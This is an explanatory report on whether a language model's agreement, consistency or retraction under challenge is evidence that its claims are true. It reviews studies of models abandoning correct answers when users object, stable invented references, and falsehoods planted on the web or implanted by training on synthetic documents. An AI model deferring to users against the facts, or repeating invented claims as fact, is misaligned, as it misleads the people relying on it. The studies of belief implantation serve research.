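An objection alone unsettled 60% of the right answers but repaired only 15% of the wrong ones. It told the model that something was wrong without giving it anything to put in place of the answer. When the user stated an answer, Qwen usually moved towards it. (Most of the apparent losses in the "objects and states the correct answer" row are scoring errors.)

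A model's agreement with a suggestion can be almost no evidence that the suggestion is correct. Qwen moved to the correct answer 70% of the time when the user simply stated it, and abandoned a correct answer 65% of the time when the user stated a wrong one. This gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.1 in favour of the suggestion. The ratio rises to about 3.2 when the message also objects to the first answer, because Qwen then resisted more of the wrong suggestions. Other models may not show the same improvement. Llama 3 8B abandoned 56 correct answers after the same kind of message, compared with Qwen's 30.

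Models can abandon an answer even when the opposing text has no speaker, so deference to the user does not fully explain why they withdraw claims. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) gave six open models six unattributed lines stating an answer. When that answer was wrong, the models abandoned 66.5% of their right answers, compared with 10.3% when they were only asked to double-check. When it was right, they corrected 63.1% of their wrong answers, so they followed the text almost equally often in both cases. However, attributing a wrong answer to a panel of experts raised the share of right answers abandoned to 79.4%.

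Challenges that name an answer should therefore be distinguished from those that only express doubt. Gupta and colleagues found that when the user named an answer, models were 14 to 50 points more likely to end up giving that answer. An argument can have a similar effect even when it expresses no disagreement. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) gave seven models arguments for wrong options after the models had answered correctly. Qwen3.5-35B abandoned 17.5% of its right answers, GPT-5.1 23.4% and Llama 3.1 8B 97.3%.

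Nikeghbal and colleagues did not test wrong first answers, so their figures do not give a likelihood ratio. They do give an upper limit, because a model cannot withdraw more than 100% of its wrong answers. When the challenge is a counter-argument, the ratio is at most 4.3 for GPT-5.1 and 1.03 for Llama 3.1 8B. If Llama withdraws a claim after reading a counter-argument, the withdrawal is almost no evidence that the claim is false, though the argument itself may be worth checking.

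Tran also followed the 81 wrong answers that the model had kept when asked to answer again. Repeating the request up to the fifth turn corrected two of them and starting a new chat corrected none, whereas giving the model the correct answer corrected 75 to 95%. A retrieved sentence helped mainly when it contained the answer. Tran then let the model abstain if it was not confident. It withdrew 94% of these wrong answers, but also 62% of the right answers it had kept after the same request. Withdrawal was therefore about 1.5 times as likely for a wrong answer as for a right one (a likelihood ratio of 1.5), even though the option to abstain produced no corrections.

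### How much a withdrawal should count

The strongest ratio comes from an experiment in which Huang and Zhang placed a complete written calculation in the conversation as Sonnet 4.6's own earlier answer. In some versions the calculation was correct. In others they introduced an error in one round and carried it through to a wrong conclusion. When the user wrote "I don't think your answer is right", Sonnet gave up 57% of the wrong answers and 6% of the right ones:

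likelihood ratio = 0.57 / 0.06 = 9.5

If a claim of this kind has a 90% chance of being true before the challenge, the odds that it is false are 1 to 9. A withdrawal multiplies those odds by 9.5, to about 1.06 to 1, so the claim now has a 49% chance of being true. The challenge "Are you sure?" gives the same ratio, with withdrawal rates of 38% for false claims and 4% for true ones.

This figure applies when the model can recheck a calculation shown in the conversation. Doubt raised the rate at which Sonnet withdrew right answers by 17 to 32 points when the conversation showed only the result, compared with 4 to 6 points when it showed every step. For GPT-4 in the FlipFlop experiment, the ratio of 2.9 would lower a claim's probability from 90% to 76%. The average ratio for "Are you sure?" across all ten models, 1.5, would lower it to 86%.

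If a model withdraws right and wrong answers at the same rate, a withdrawal should not lower confidence in the claim, even though the model no longer supports it. The model's first answer is still evidence for the claim.

A withdrawal is more useful when the model gives a new calculation or a specific reason, because the user can examine it. An apology doesn't reliably show that the model has changed its answer. In one of Lee's tests, OLMo 2 7B opened 80% of its replies to a challenge by conceding to the user, but abandoned only 19.7% of its right answers.

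Developers can train models to resist challenges, but this makes a withdrawal stronger evidence that the claim is false only if the models keep withdrawing wrong answers. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to keep its right answers under pressure. On fact-checking questions, the rate at which it gave in fell by 33 percentage points, but the rate at which it corrected a wrong answer when shown evidence for the right one fell by about 50. Lee got a similar result by adjusting Qwen3-4B's internal activations, which cut the loss of right answers from 6.1% to zero but also cut corrections from 13.8% to 1.5%.

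Some recent models hardly ever change their answers under challenge. On Huang and Zhang's moral questions, GPT-6 Astra changed its usual answer in only 2 of 24,000 replays. If it keeps its wrong factual answers just as consistently, its failure to withdraw a claim is no evidence that the claim is true.

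## Why false claims can pass every question

A false claim passes a self-check if the model gives the same false answer every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls this a *self-consistent error* and tests for it by having the model answer a question once at temperature 0 and then 15 more times at temperature 0.5. The error is self-consistent if the first answer is wrong and all 15 later answers mean the same thing as the first. If any of them differs in meaning, the error counts as inconsistent.

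A model can repeat an answer 15 times even if it gives that answer a probability well below 100%. Suppose a question has two possible one-token answers, and the model gives the wrong one a probability of 82% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 that probability rises to about 95%, so all 15 samples would be wrong about half the time. At temperature 1 they would all be wrong only about 5% of the time. More false claims therefore pass a repeated-sampling check at a low temperature.

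### How often models repeat their errors

Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

This trend can make a failed check weaker evidence in a larger model. The table illustrates this with made-up numbers for 1,000 answers from each of two models. In this example, 10% of true answers, 80% of inconsistent errors and no self-consistent errors fail the check.

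| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | 600 | 850 |
| Inconsistent errors | 300 | 50 |
| Self-consistent errors | 100 | 100 |
| True answers that fail | 60 | 85 |
| False answers that fail | 240 | 40 |
| Likelihood ratio | 6 | 2.7 |
| Share of failed answers that are false | 80% | 32% |
| Share of passed answers that are false | 23% | 13% |

Most of the larger model's answers that fail are true. An answer that passes is still more likely to be true than one that passes in the smaller model, but only because the larger model makes fewer errors to begin with. The larger model probably also repeats its true answers more reliably, in which case the ratio would fall less.

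The researchers then measured how well several methods distinguish each kind of error from correct answers. These are the AUROC scores for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, where 0.5 is guessing:

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Average token probability | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| P(True) | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Probe of the model's activations | 0.93 | 0.79 |

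The 0.52 for semantic entropy follows almost directly from the definition of a self-consistent error. An error is self-consistent only if the samples agree, and samples that agree have low entropy, so the method has little chance of separating these errors from correct answers.

The P(True) scores are more informative, because judging an answer is a different task from repeating it. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width and the threshold rejects 20% of correct answers, it also rejects about 64% of the inconsistent errors and 43% of the self-consistent ones, which gives likelihood ratios of about 3.2 and 2.2. A claim that the model repeats however often it is resampled can therefore still fail when the model judges it, though less often than an unstable one.

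Newer models that reason before answering may repeat their errors more. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two sizes of Qwen3 with the reasoning mode on and off, which leaves the model itself unchanged. Each version answered every problem eight times. For each problem, Althoubi calculated the probability that two wrong answers drawn at random are the same:

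C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Here n is the number of wrong answers to the problem, and nₐ is how many of them are answer a. If four of five wrong answers are the same, C is (4 × 3)/(5 × 4) = 0.6.

C was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons, across both model sizes and five sets of problems. On one set of mathematics problems, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger model. The versions with and without reasoning got different problems wrong, so Althoubi repeated the comparison using only problems on which both had made at least two errors. C was again higher with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough data.

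With reasoning, the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were correct also fell, from 37% to 14% on average. The reasoning versions therefore made fewer false claims, but each one was harder to expose by asking again. The problems were all mathematics or multiple choice, so the result may not hold for facts that a model has to recall.

A model that answers more consistently is not necessarily more accurate. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) drew 50 answers to each question in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. GPT-4.1 had the highest average agreement of the models tested, at 0.89, but was no more accurate than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. According to Althoubi, the study also found that GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the questions where its agreement exceeded 0.8, and that shuffling the options cut the accuracy of the majority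 answer from 50% to 29%. Some of the agreement therefore came from a tendency to pick a certain position in the list. In a medical case study, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* found that, after accounting for benchmark scores, more self-consistent models were more vulnerable to mistakes that clinicians had confirmed.

### Guesses that come out the same every time

Tan and colleagues don't settle what causes self-consistent errors, but they suggest misconceptions in the training data and biases from later training. A model can also repeat a false answer that appears nowhere in its data. When Agrawal and colleagues asked GPT-4 for computer-science references, it produced the title "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making", which they labelled as invented. They asked in three separate sessions who wrote it, and each time GPT-4 named Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman, who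 wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*.

When asked who wrote "Exploratory Data Analysis and the Role of Visualization", an invented title, GPT-4 named John W. Tukey in two sessions out of three. Tukey wrote the classic book *Exploratory Data Analysis*. The question doesn't expose the invented title because that title contains the whole of the real one, and the model has learned who wrote the real book.

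Agrawal and colleagues examined 30 invented titles from GPT-4 and 30 from ChatGPT, and found one in each group with a perfect score for author overlap. Both closely resembled real titles. Asking the models directly whether a work exists has a similar weakness, since the answer was sometimes yes for titles that merely sounded plausible, such as a survey of a topic that has no such survey.

Invented names can recur even when the model is given the correct options. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude had to select genes from a table of experimental results. Claude's answers included 20 identifiers per run that looked like gene names but were not in the table, and invalid identifiers recurred across runs. ChatGPT and Gemini produced none.

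Training after pretraining may make such stable guesses more common. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five pretrained models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with their chat versions on about 22,000 factual questions. It counted a wrong answer as confident if the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities was at least 0.95.

The pretrained models each made between 38 and 104 confident errors, and the chat versions each made between 560 and 2,061. The number of confident correct answers also rose in the chat versions, but by a smaller factor. As a result, 3 to 4% of the pretrained models' confident answers were wrong, compared with 11 to 26% of the chat versions' (calculated from the paper's counts).

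When Huang and colleagues sampled the chat models again at temperature 0.7, 68.4% of the confident errors were rigid, meaning the new samples gave the same false name. Confident errors were most common for fairly obscure subjects, which suggests that many were guesses rather than popular misconceptions. The researchers also tried five remedies, including asking the model to correct itself and comparing repeated samples. With settings that kept at least 97% of correct answers, none removed more than about 8% of the confident errors.

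Huang and colleagues report that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 for pretrained models to 0.51 for chat models. Phillips and colleagues measured much higher values, 0.75 to 0.88, for other small models on trivia questions. Huang and colleagues say they drew the extra samples for confident errors, so the 0.51 may apply only to confident answers. That figure is close to what Tan and colleagues found for self-consistent errors.

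### Misconceptions in the training text

If most passages on a subject repeat a misconception, such as the belief that people use only 10% of their brains, the model's most probable answer is likely to be false. The false claim can also pass indirect questions, because the texts that repeat it often include supporting reasons and details.

In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans built a test called TruthfulQA around this problem. It has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. The best model they tested answered 58% truthfully, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, presumably because they had learned everything better, including the misconceptions.

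Those models are long out of date, and the test measured whether answers were true, not whether they stayed the same. A famous misconception may also be less of a problem than an obscure one, because many texts mention the famous one only to correct it. A false date that several websites have copied from one another may have no correction in the training data.

### Facts that have changed

A claim can be true when a model's training data ends and false by the time somebody reads it. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, asked a Llama 2 model who governed Pennsylvania in 2024. It named Tom Wolf, who was governor at the model's cutoff in September 2022, but by 2024 the governor was Josh Shapiro. Asking again is unlikely to reveal the error, because the training data supports the old answer and predates the change. Even a model that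 has since learned the new answer may still accept the old one.

The researchers tested six chat models with up to 9 billion parameters on 3,511 questions about heads of government, sports coaches, chairs of organisations and company owners. They measured how well existing methods could pick out facts that had changed since each model's cutoff. Semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.54, and no method based on uncertainty, correctness or consistency averaged more than 0.56.

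These scores concern whether a fact has changed, not whether the answer is false, and the models also got some unchanged facts wrong. More direct evidence comes from wrong answers about changed facts in which the model named someone who had already left the post before the cutoff. An entropy threshold missed 55% of these answers, and 31% of all these answers had lower entropy than the median correct answer. If entropy did not distinguish these answers from correct ones, that share would be about 50%. The models were therefore somewhat less certain of these outdated answers than of correct ones, but the overlap in entropy was large.

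An estimate that ignores the model's answers did better, with an AUROC of 0.71. It uses only how often the post changed hands in the past:

probability of a change = 1 − exp(−ρ · t)

where ρ is the average number of changes per year before the cutoff and t is the number of years since. For a coaching job that changed hands every two years on average, ρ is 0.5, and three years after the cutoff the formula gives 78%. It was no better than guessing for the 8% of questions about posts with no earlier change on record.

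For claims of this kind, the subject of the claim and the age of the model can be a better guide to whether the claim is true than the model's consistency. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) labels 4,031 questions by how often the answer changes and whether that rate depends on the circumstances.

The models' activations did contain a usable signal of whether a fact had changed since the cutoff. Elbadry and colleagues trained a simple classifier on them to predict such changes, and it scored between 0.80 and 0.93. Its predictions were largely unrelated to how certain the model was, which helps explain why checks based on uncertainty miss outdated facts.

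### Falsehoods that someone planted

People can also put falsehoods on the web deliberately. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented bixonimania, a condition of the skin around the eyes. She mentioned it in blogs and preprints, which are papers that have not been peer reviewed. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she describes the clues she left. The authors worked at a nonexistent university, thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise for the use of their lab, and stated that the entire paper was made up.

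After ruling out more common conditions, chatbots still suggested bixonimania to users who described red eyelids and long hours at a screen. A peer-reviewed paper then cited it as an emerging condition, and Osmanovic Thunström thinks this made chatbots more likely to treat it as real. She also notes that chatbots take in current information from the internet, so they may have found the papers by searching instead of learning about the disease in training.

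### False facts implanted by training

To test how a falsehood from the training data holds up under questioning, researchers need to control what the model learns. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on documents that presented a false fact as true, using 24 false facts one at a time. Some were plausible events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022. Others were technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane, or blatant ones, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. In this report's terms, all 24 claims were grounded but incorrect.

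The trained models mostly kept giving answers that fitted the false fact when challenged. In one test, researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles, but this lowered the share of such answers only slightly. In another, the model had to find the error in a passage that stated the false fact, and it usually failed unless the fact was among the least plausible. A model without this training also usually gave answers that fitted the false fact when the researchers described it in the prompt, but far fewer of its answers did so when it was challenged in the same way.

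Slocum and colleagues also had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the false fact for four turns, pointing out contradictions. The trained models mostly held to the false fact and often defended it with details from their training documents. A model's refusal to withdraw a claim under this kind of challenge may therefore show only that its training data supported the claim well.

More reasoning made little difference. The researchers implanted six of the false facts in Qwen3-32B and used four methods to make it reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens. They told it to consider how reliable its information was and whether it conflicted with other facts. None of the methods consistently reduced the number of answers that fitted the false facts. One model, trained on the false claim that cakes should bake at 450°F, mentioned the common advice of 350°F but still settled on 450°F. Models rarely reversed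 a conclusion they had reached early in their reasoning.

The models' answers to indirect questions were also consistent with the implanted facts. A model trained on the cake claim would use the wrong temperature when writing code for a smart oven, and the claim affected its estimate of a bakery's equipment maintenance costs. The training documents had supplied consistent details about the claim, whereas most invented paper titles have no such details behind them.

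Blatantly false facts held up less well. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The law failed this check because the model had learned a great deal of physics that conflicts with it. The probability the model gave to a false answer before this training, used as a measure of plausibility, predicted fairly well how firmly the false fact took hold.

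Unlike ordinary training, the experiment used 40,000 documents per fact, all written to support it, and the effect typically took between 2,000 and 10,000 to appear. Few falsehoods on the web get such uniform support. But these false facts had to override what the model had already learned, which a falsehood about an obscure subject would not have to do. It mattered little whether the people and institutions in the documents seemed credible, but the false facts took hold more firmly when the documents stated them clearly and consistently.

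The tests of scrutiny and debate can't be used to calculate a likelihood ratio, because they included false claims but no comparable true ones. If true claims pass at about the same rate, the ratio is close to 1. Examining a model's activations doesn't always expose false claims either. In a smaller Llama model, a classifier trained to detect false statements missed every implanted fact about events after the cutoff and three of the five about earlier events.

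### False facts in the prompt

When a false fact appears only in the prompt, the model's answers usually show where it came from. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put false facts in a marked section of the prompt for Qwen3-8B. When the unmodified model went along with one, it almost always named the prompt as its source. On simple questions, it presented the false fact as its own knowledge only 9% of the time.

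The researchers then trained the model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document's fact in the prompt. Training on 10,000 facts raised the figure to 86% for false facts that were not in the training set. They also decoded the model's activations into words and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong". The original model produced many more of these terms when the prompt contained a false fact than when it contained a true one, but the trained model produced similar numbers for both.

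In one test, the user asked whether the model was sure and then told it that authoritative sources disagreed. The model trained to accept facts from the prompt still gave up the false fact more often than models trained on that particular fact. Its answers also depended on the false fact being in the prompt, so asking again in a new session without it would remove the source of the error, which is not the case for a falsehood learned in training.

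## Why a model cannot certify truth by questioning itself

A language model's answers are connected to the world only through the text it learned from. People observe events and write about them, and training turns their writing into the parameters the model uses to produce every answer. If several websites give the wrong birth date for a politician and the model has learned that date, a follow-up question doesn't let it check the birth certificate. The question can only reveal more of what the model learned from text.

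### The data-processing inequality

A theorem of information theory sets the limit for chains like this. Write W for the facts of the world, D for the training data, M for the trained model and A for all the answers it gives. The *mutual information* I(W; A) is the average amount by which the answers reduce uncertainty about W. It is 0 if the answers are unrelated to the facts, and 1 bit if they settle a yes/no question on which both answers were equally likely. The *data-processing inequality* is

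I(W; A) ≤ I(W; M) ≤ I(W; D)

The answers cannot contain more information about the world than the model does, and the model cannot contain more than its training data.

The inequality holds if, once the model is fixed, nothing else that affects its answers carries information about the facts. Random sampling meets this condition, but a web search, a document in the prompt, or a question whose wording reveals what the user knows violates it. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) notes that the inequality concerns random variables with a specified joint distribution, so it applies to a real conversation only if the assumed chain describes that conversation correctly. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) applies the inequality to a chain from a dataset through a verbal description to a model's output.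 It accepts that users can avoid the limit on small tasks by putting the data itself in the prompt.

Further questions can still be worth asking, because a single answer rarely reveals everything the model has learned. Suppose a politician was born on one of two dates, both equally likely. The training text has a 90% chance of giving the right date, and the model has learned whichever date the text gives, but each answer has only an 80% chance of stating that date. One answer then has a 74% chance of being right. If two answers agree, the chance is 85%, and if three agree, it is 89%. More agreeing answers can't raise it above 90%, because they only show which date the model learned, and the text may have given the wrong one.

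More computing, like more questions, can improve access to the information in the original observations, as *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors* puts it, but it cannot add to that information.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion on philosophical grounds in *Are Language Models Rational?* They argue that, whereas a belief is defective if it is false, a model's internal states after pretraining are defective only if they predict the data badly. Even if a model has a detailed internal picture of the world, the picture that best predicts text could be simpler than the world and wrong.

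They limit this argument to models that have only learned to predict text. If human raters reward truthful answers in later training, tracking truth can become part of the function of the model's internal states. In the chain, the ratings are additional training data that contain some of what the raters knew. The ratings can therefore raise the ceiling during training, but questions that a user asks afterwards cannot.

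### A hundred claims

Suppose a model makes 100 claims, and a self-check could tell perfectly whether it had learned each one from its training data.

| | Learned | Not learned |
|---|---|---|
| True | 60 | 10 |
| False | 10 | 20 |

The 20 claims in the bottom right are invented. The 10 above them are guesses that happen to be right, such as a birthplace the model inferred from a surname. The numbers are hypothetical.

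The perfect check passes the 70 learned claims, and 60 of those are true. A claim that passes is therefore 86% likely to be true, compared with 70% before the check. But 10 of the 30 claims that fail, or a third, are also true. False claims fail at about 4.7 times the rate of true ones, which is the likelihood ratio (20/30) / (10/70).

A real check is less accurate. If it correctly classified 80% of the learned claims and 80% of the others, 62 claims would pass, and 50 of them (81%) would be true. Asking more and better questions could raise that figure to at most 86%, because the 10 learned falsehoods pass any test of what the model learned.

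*A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) gives a general formula for this remainder. If a share α of claims is false, and a share c of those errors is missed by every available critic, adding more critics of the same kind cannot bring the error rate below α · c. Here α is 0.3 and c is one third, so 10 claims in 100 stay false and undetected. The paper concludes that lowering c requires something new, such as fresh evidence, a different kind of tool or a formal check.

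The 86% figure assumes that nothing inside the model distinguishes the 10 learned falsehoods from the 60 learned truths. This assumption can fail if the model has also processed texts that conflict with a falsehood, such as the inverse cube law of gravity in the experiments of Slocum and colleagues. A check that brings out such conflicts could do better than 86%. Its accuracy would then be limited by what the training texts support when taken together, and the limit would return to 86% for subjects on which they all repeat the same error.

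Conflicts can also be hard to find when a passage describes every mechanism correctly but combines them into a false conclusion. *Autolearn* (2026), which has a model question itself about new material before learning it, calls this the method's structural blind spot. The paper also warns that a model with systematically wrong beliefs will validate errors that fit them.

A user cannot find the 86% figure by questioning the model, either. If the same texts had been wrong about 35 of the 70 learned claims instead of 10, training would have produced the same model and the same 70 claims would have passed, but only half of them would have been true.

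*The Verification Tax* (2026) proves a theorem of this kind about *calibration error*, the gap between a model's confidence and its actual accuracy. Without correct answers to compare with, any estimate of this error based on the model's own signals is off by at least 0.5 in the worst case, on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, a model that is fully confident in every answer has a calibration error of 0 if all its answers are true and 1 if they are all false, so any estimate is off by at least 0.5 in one of these cases.

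The paper adds that self-reported hallucination rates have no information content. That is too strong for ordinary use, since the theorem covers every possible relation between confidence and truth, including absurd ones. The paper's own measurements show that the model's confidence correlates with correctness, although the size of the error in that confidence could not be inferred from the confidence alone.

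### Several copies of one newspaper

Ludwig Wittgenstein describes a similar mistake in section 265 of his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Someone who is unsure when a train leaves tries to check the time by picturing the timetable page. The picture comes from the same memory, so it cannot confirm that the memory is right. Wittgenstein compares this to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure its reports are true. *Hauptli’s Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein’s Philosophical Investigations* highlights the remark that "justification consists in appealing to something independent".

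If a digit is smudged in one copy of a newspaper, a second copy can show what was printed. Repeated samples from a model help in the same way, by showing whether an answer was a stray result of random sampling. Neither can correct an error that came from the reporter or from what the model learned.

Later philosophers examined the use of a source to establish its own reliability, which William Alston called *epistemic circularity* in a 1986 paper of that name. A person might argue that eyesight is reliable because, on many occasions, they seemed to see a cup and there was a cup. They know there was a cup only by looking, so the argument relies on eyesight, although it isn't circular in the ordinary sense of having its conclusion among its premises. In *The Reliability of Sense Perception* (1993), Alston observes that a crystal-ball gazer could defend crystal balls in the same way.

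Jonathan Vogel's "Reliabilism Leveled" (2000) describes a driver, Roxanne, who trusts her fuel gauge without knowing whether it works. When it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full. Because the reading matches that conclusion, she also concludes that the gauge was right this time. After many such readings she infers that the gauge is reliable, although she has never checked it against anything else. Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem affects any theory on which a source can provide knowledge before anyone knows the source is reliable.

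A user who asked a model 100 questions, believed every answer, and then scored the model 100 out of 100 would be bootstrapping. A self-check is better than Roxanne's procedure because a claim can fail it, and the failures are evidence about whether the model's answers are stable. But treating every pass as a correct answer would repeat her mistake, since nobody has compared the answers with the facts.

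According to Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, that comparison separates legitimate evidence from bootstrapping. Relying on an agent's record is legitimate if somebody established the record by checking the agent's conclusions against the facts. A likelihood ratio from a test with known answers meets this standard, but the self-check alone cannot supply that ratio.

### When agreement is evidence of truth

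Agreement can be strong evidence. In *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946), C. I. Lewis considers several unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same detailed story. None deserves much trust alone, but their agreement makes the story probable because separate mistakes or lies would be unlikely to match.

The calculation is short. Suppose a question has n possible answers, all equally likely beforehand. Each of k witnesses is right with probability r, and wrong answers are spread evenly over the other n − 1 possibilities. If the witnesses are independent and all agree, the probability that they are right is

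rᵏ / [rᵏ + (1 − r)ᵏ / (n − 1)ᵏ⁻¹]

The table assumes ten possible answers and witnesses who are right 30% of the time. In the last two columns, the witnesses sometimes or always repeat a single source, which is also right 30% of the time.

| Witnesses who agree | Independent | Even chance of a single source | Always a single source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 62% | 34% | 30% |
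| 3 | 86% | 32% | 30% |

When copying is as likely as not, agreement loses nearly all its value as evidence. Three matching reports are then slightly weaker evidence than two, because three are more likely than two to match through copying rather than separate knowledge.

Two reports are independent only if, given the true answer, learning one does not change the probabilities for the other. Two samples from a language model do not meet this condition. If the model has learned a false date, one sample with that date makes a second sample with it more likely, whatever the true date is. The samples are independent only given the model's probabilities for each answer. Agreement between them is therefore strong evidence of the model's most probable answer, but it is evidence about the world only to the extent that this answer tends to be right.

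Each witness also needs some credibility of their own. If the witnesses in the example were right only 10% of the time, no better than picking one of the ten answers at random, their agreement would leave the probability at 10%.

A more coherent story is not always more probable, even when it comes from independent and partly reliable witnesses. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), and Erik Olsson, in *Against Coherence* (2005), each proved a version of this result. No measure of how well a set of statements fits together always ranks the more probable set higher, even when everything else is equal. A model's longer answers should therefore not gain credibility just because their parts fit together, particularly since one model wrote them all.

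One reply to the newspaper comparison is that a model learns from millions of authors, so it resembles a library more than a single newspaper. This is partly right. If many authors reported an event independently, their agreement is good evidence, and the model may be confident because of it. Questioning the model can bring that evidence out, but the evidence came from the training text, so asking again adds no more. Websites also copy from one another, and the model's answer does not show whether a hundred pages reported something independently or copied it from one source.

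### Consistent forecasts

In some experiments, models that were more consistent, or that researchers made more consistent, were also more accurate, which seems to contradict the limit. Forecasting is a good test case because the facts become known later. Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25.

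In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked models logically related questions and measured how much a gambler could be guaranteed to win by betting against the answers. For example, if a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same election, a gambler can bet against both and profit whatever happens.

More consistent forecasters tended to have better (lower) Brier scores. On questions from prediction markets, the correlation between overall inconsistency and the Brier score was 0.62 with the gambling measure and 0.85 with a statistical one. On questions made from news articles, the correlations were 0.49 and 0.66. They varied widely by type of check. With the gambling measure, inconsistency between conditional probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 on market questions and 0.71 on news questions,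 but inconsistency between the probabilities of an event and its opposite had a correlation of −0.36 on news questions.

Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, so these correlations between forecasters do not show that consistency caused the accuracy. To test whether it did, the researchers adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove the gambler's profit. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but neither their accuracy nor their consistency on other checks reliably improved. Even a forecaster who answers 50% to every question would pass several of the checks.

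Removing an inconsistency can nevertheless improve accuracy without any new information. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.5 and its opposite 0.7. The smallest change that makes them add up to 1 is to subtract 0.1 from each. If the event happens, the sum of the two squared errors falls from 0.74 to 0.72. If it doesn't, the sum falls from 0.34 to 0.32. The error falls either way because exactly one of the two outcomes must occur, so the original probabilities should have added up to 1.

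This gain is compatible with the data-processing inequality because the correction uses logic to combine two imperfect readings of information the model already holds. It changes nothing if the forecasts already add up to 1, however wrong they are. It can also make a single forecast worse. If the event in the example happens, the squared error of the first forecast rises from 0.25 to 0.36, although the total squared error for the pair falls.

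Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) achieved a larger improvement in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. They had GPT-5.1 forecast each event together with several related ones, then trained a smaller model to revise all the forecasts together, given the reasoning behind them. The table gives the change relative to the original forecasts. The last column covers probabilities that should add up to 1.

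| Method | Brier score | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model revises the forecasts | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten separate runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| Smallest change that makes the forecasts consistent | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without special training | +4.0% | −100% |

The two methods that removed every inconsistency did worst. One gained less than a third as much accuracy as the trained model, and the other lost accuracy. When Yuan and colleagues removed the written reasoning, the trained model's improvement shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%, about the same as the improvement from the purely arithmetical correction. Most of the gain therefore came from the contents of the reasoning.

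Those contents included information about the world. GPT-5.1 searched the news for each question, so related questions could return different articles, and the smaller model learned from the actual outcomes of earlier events. Because the answers drew on these two additional inputs, the 9.3% does not measure what a model can achieve by questioning itself.

### Training a model to agree with itself

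Training a model to check itself can also reduce false answers. Altinisik and colleagues trained eight models with 2 to 12 billion parameters to question their own answers and abstain when the results conflicted. On trivia questions, Gemma 2 9B's share of wrong answers fell from 22.0% to 10.0%, while its share of right answers fell from 77.0% to 74.7%. After training, it abstained on the rest.

As the limit predicts, right answers became less frequent in all eight models, by 1 to 6 percentage points in the version of the method that hides the most false material during training. The models became better at detecting which of their answers had little support, as the perfect check does in the example of the hundred claims, but they gained no new facts.

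After training, Gemma 2 9B abstained on about 6% of the questions it had previously answered correctly and nearly half of those it had answered wrongly, a likelihood ratio of about 8. Comparing repeated samples from the untrained model gave almost the same ratio. Training made a much greater difference for Llama 3.1 8B. With repeated sampling, it abstained on more than a quarter of the questions it could answer, compared with about 7% after training.

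Altinisik and colleagues also brought outside information into training by using reference answers to select their examples, so the models learned which patterns in their own answers are associated with errors. Examples generated by a different family of models did not teach them when to abstain, which suggests that each model has to learn to recognize its own signals of uncertainty.

Training without reference answers is riskier. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each mathematics problem 32 times and rewarded every answer that matched the most common one. Accuracy on new problems peaked at about double the original model's. With two of the three training sets, that peak roughly matched the accuracy achieved by rewarding correct answers.

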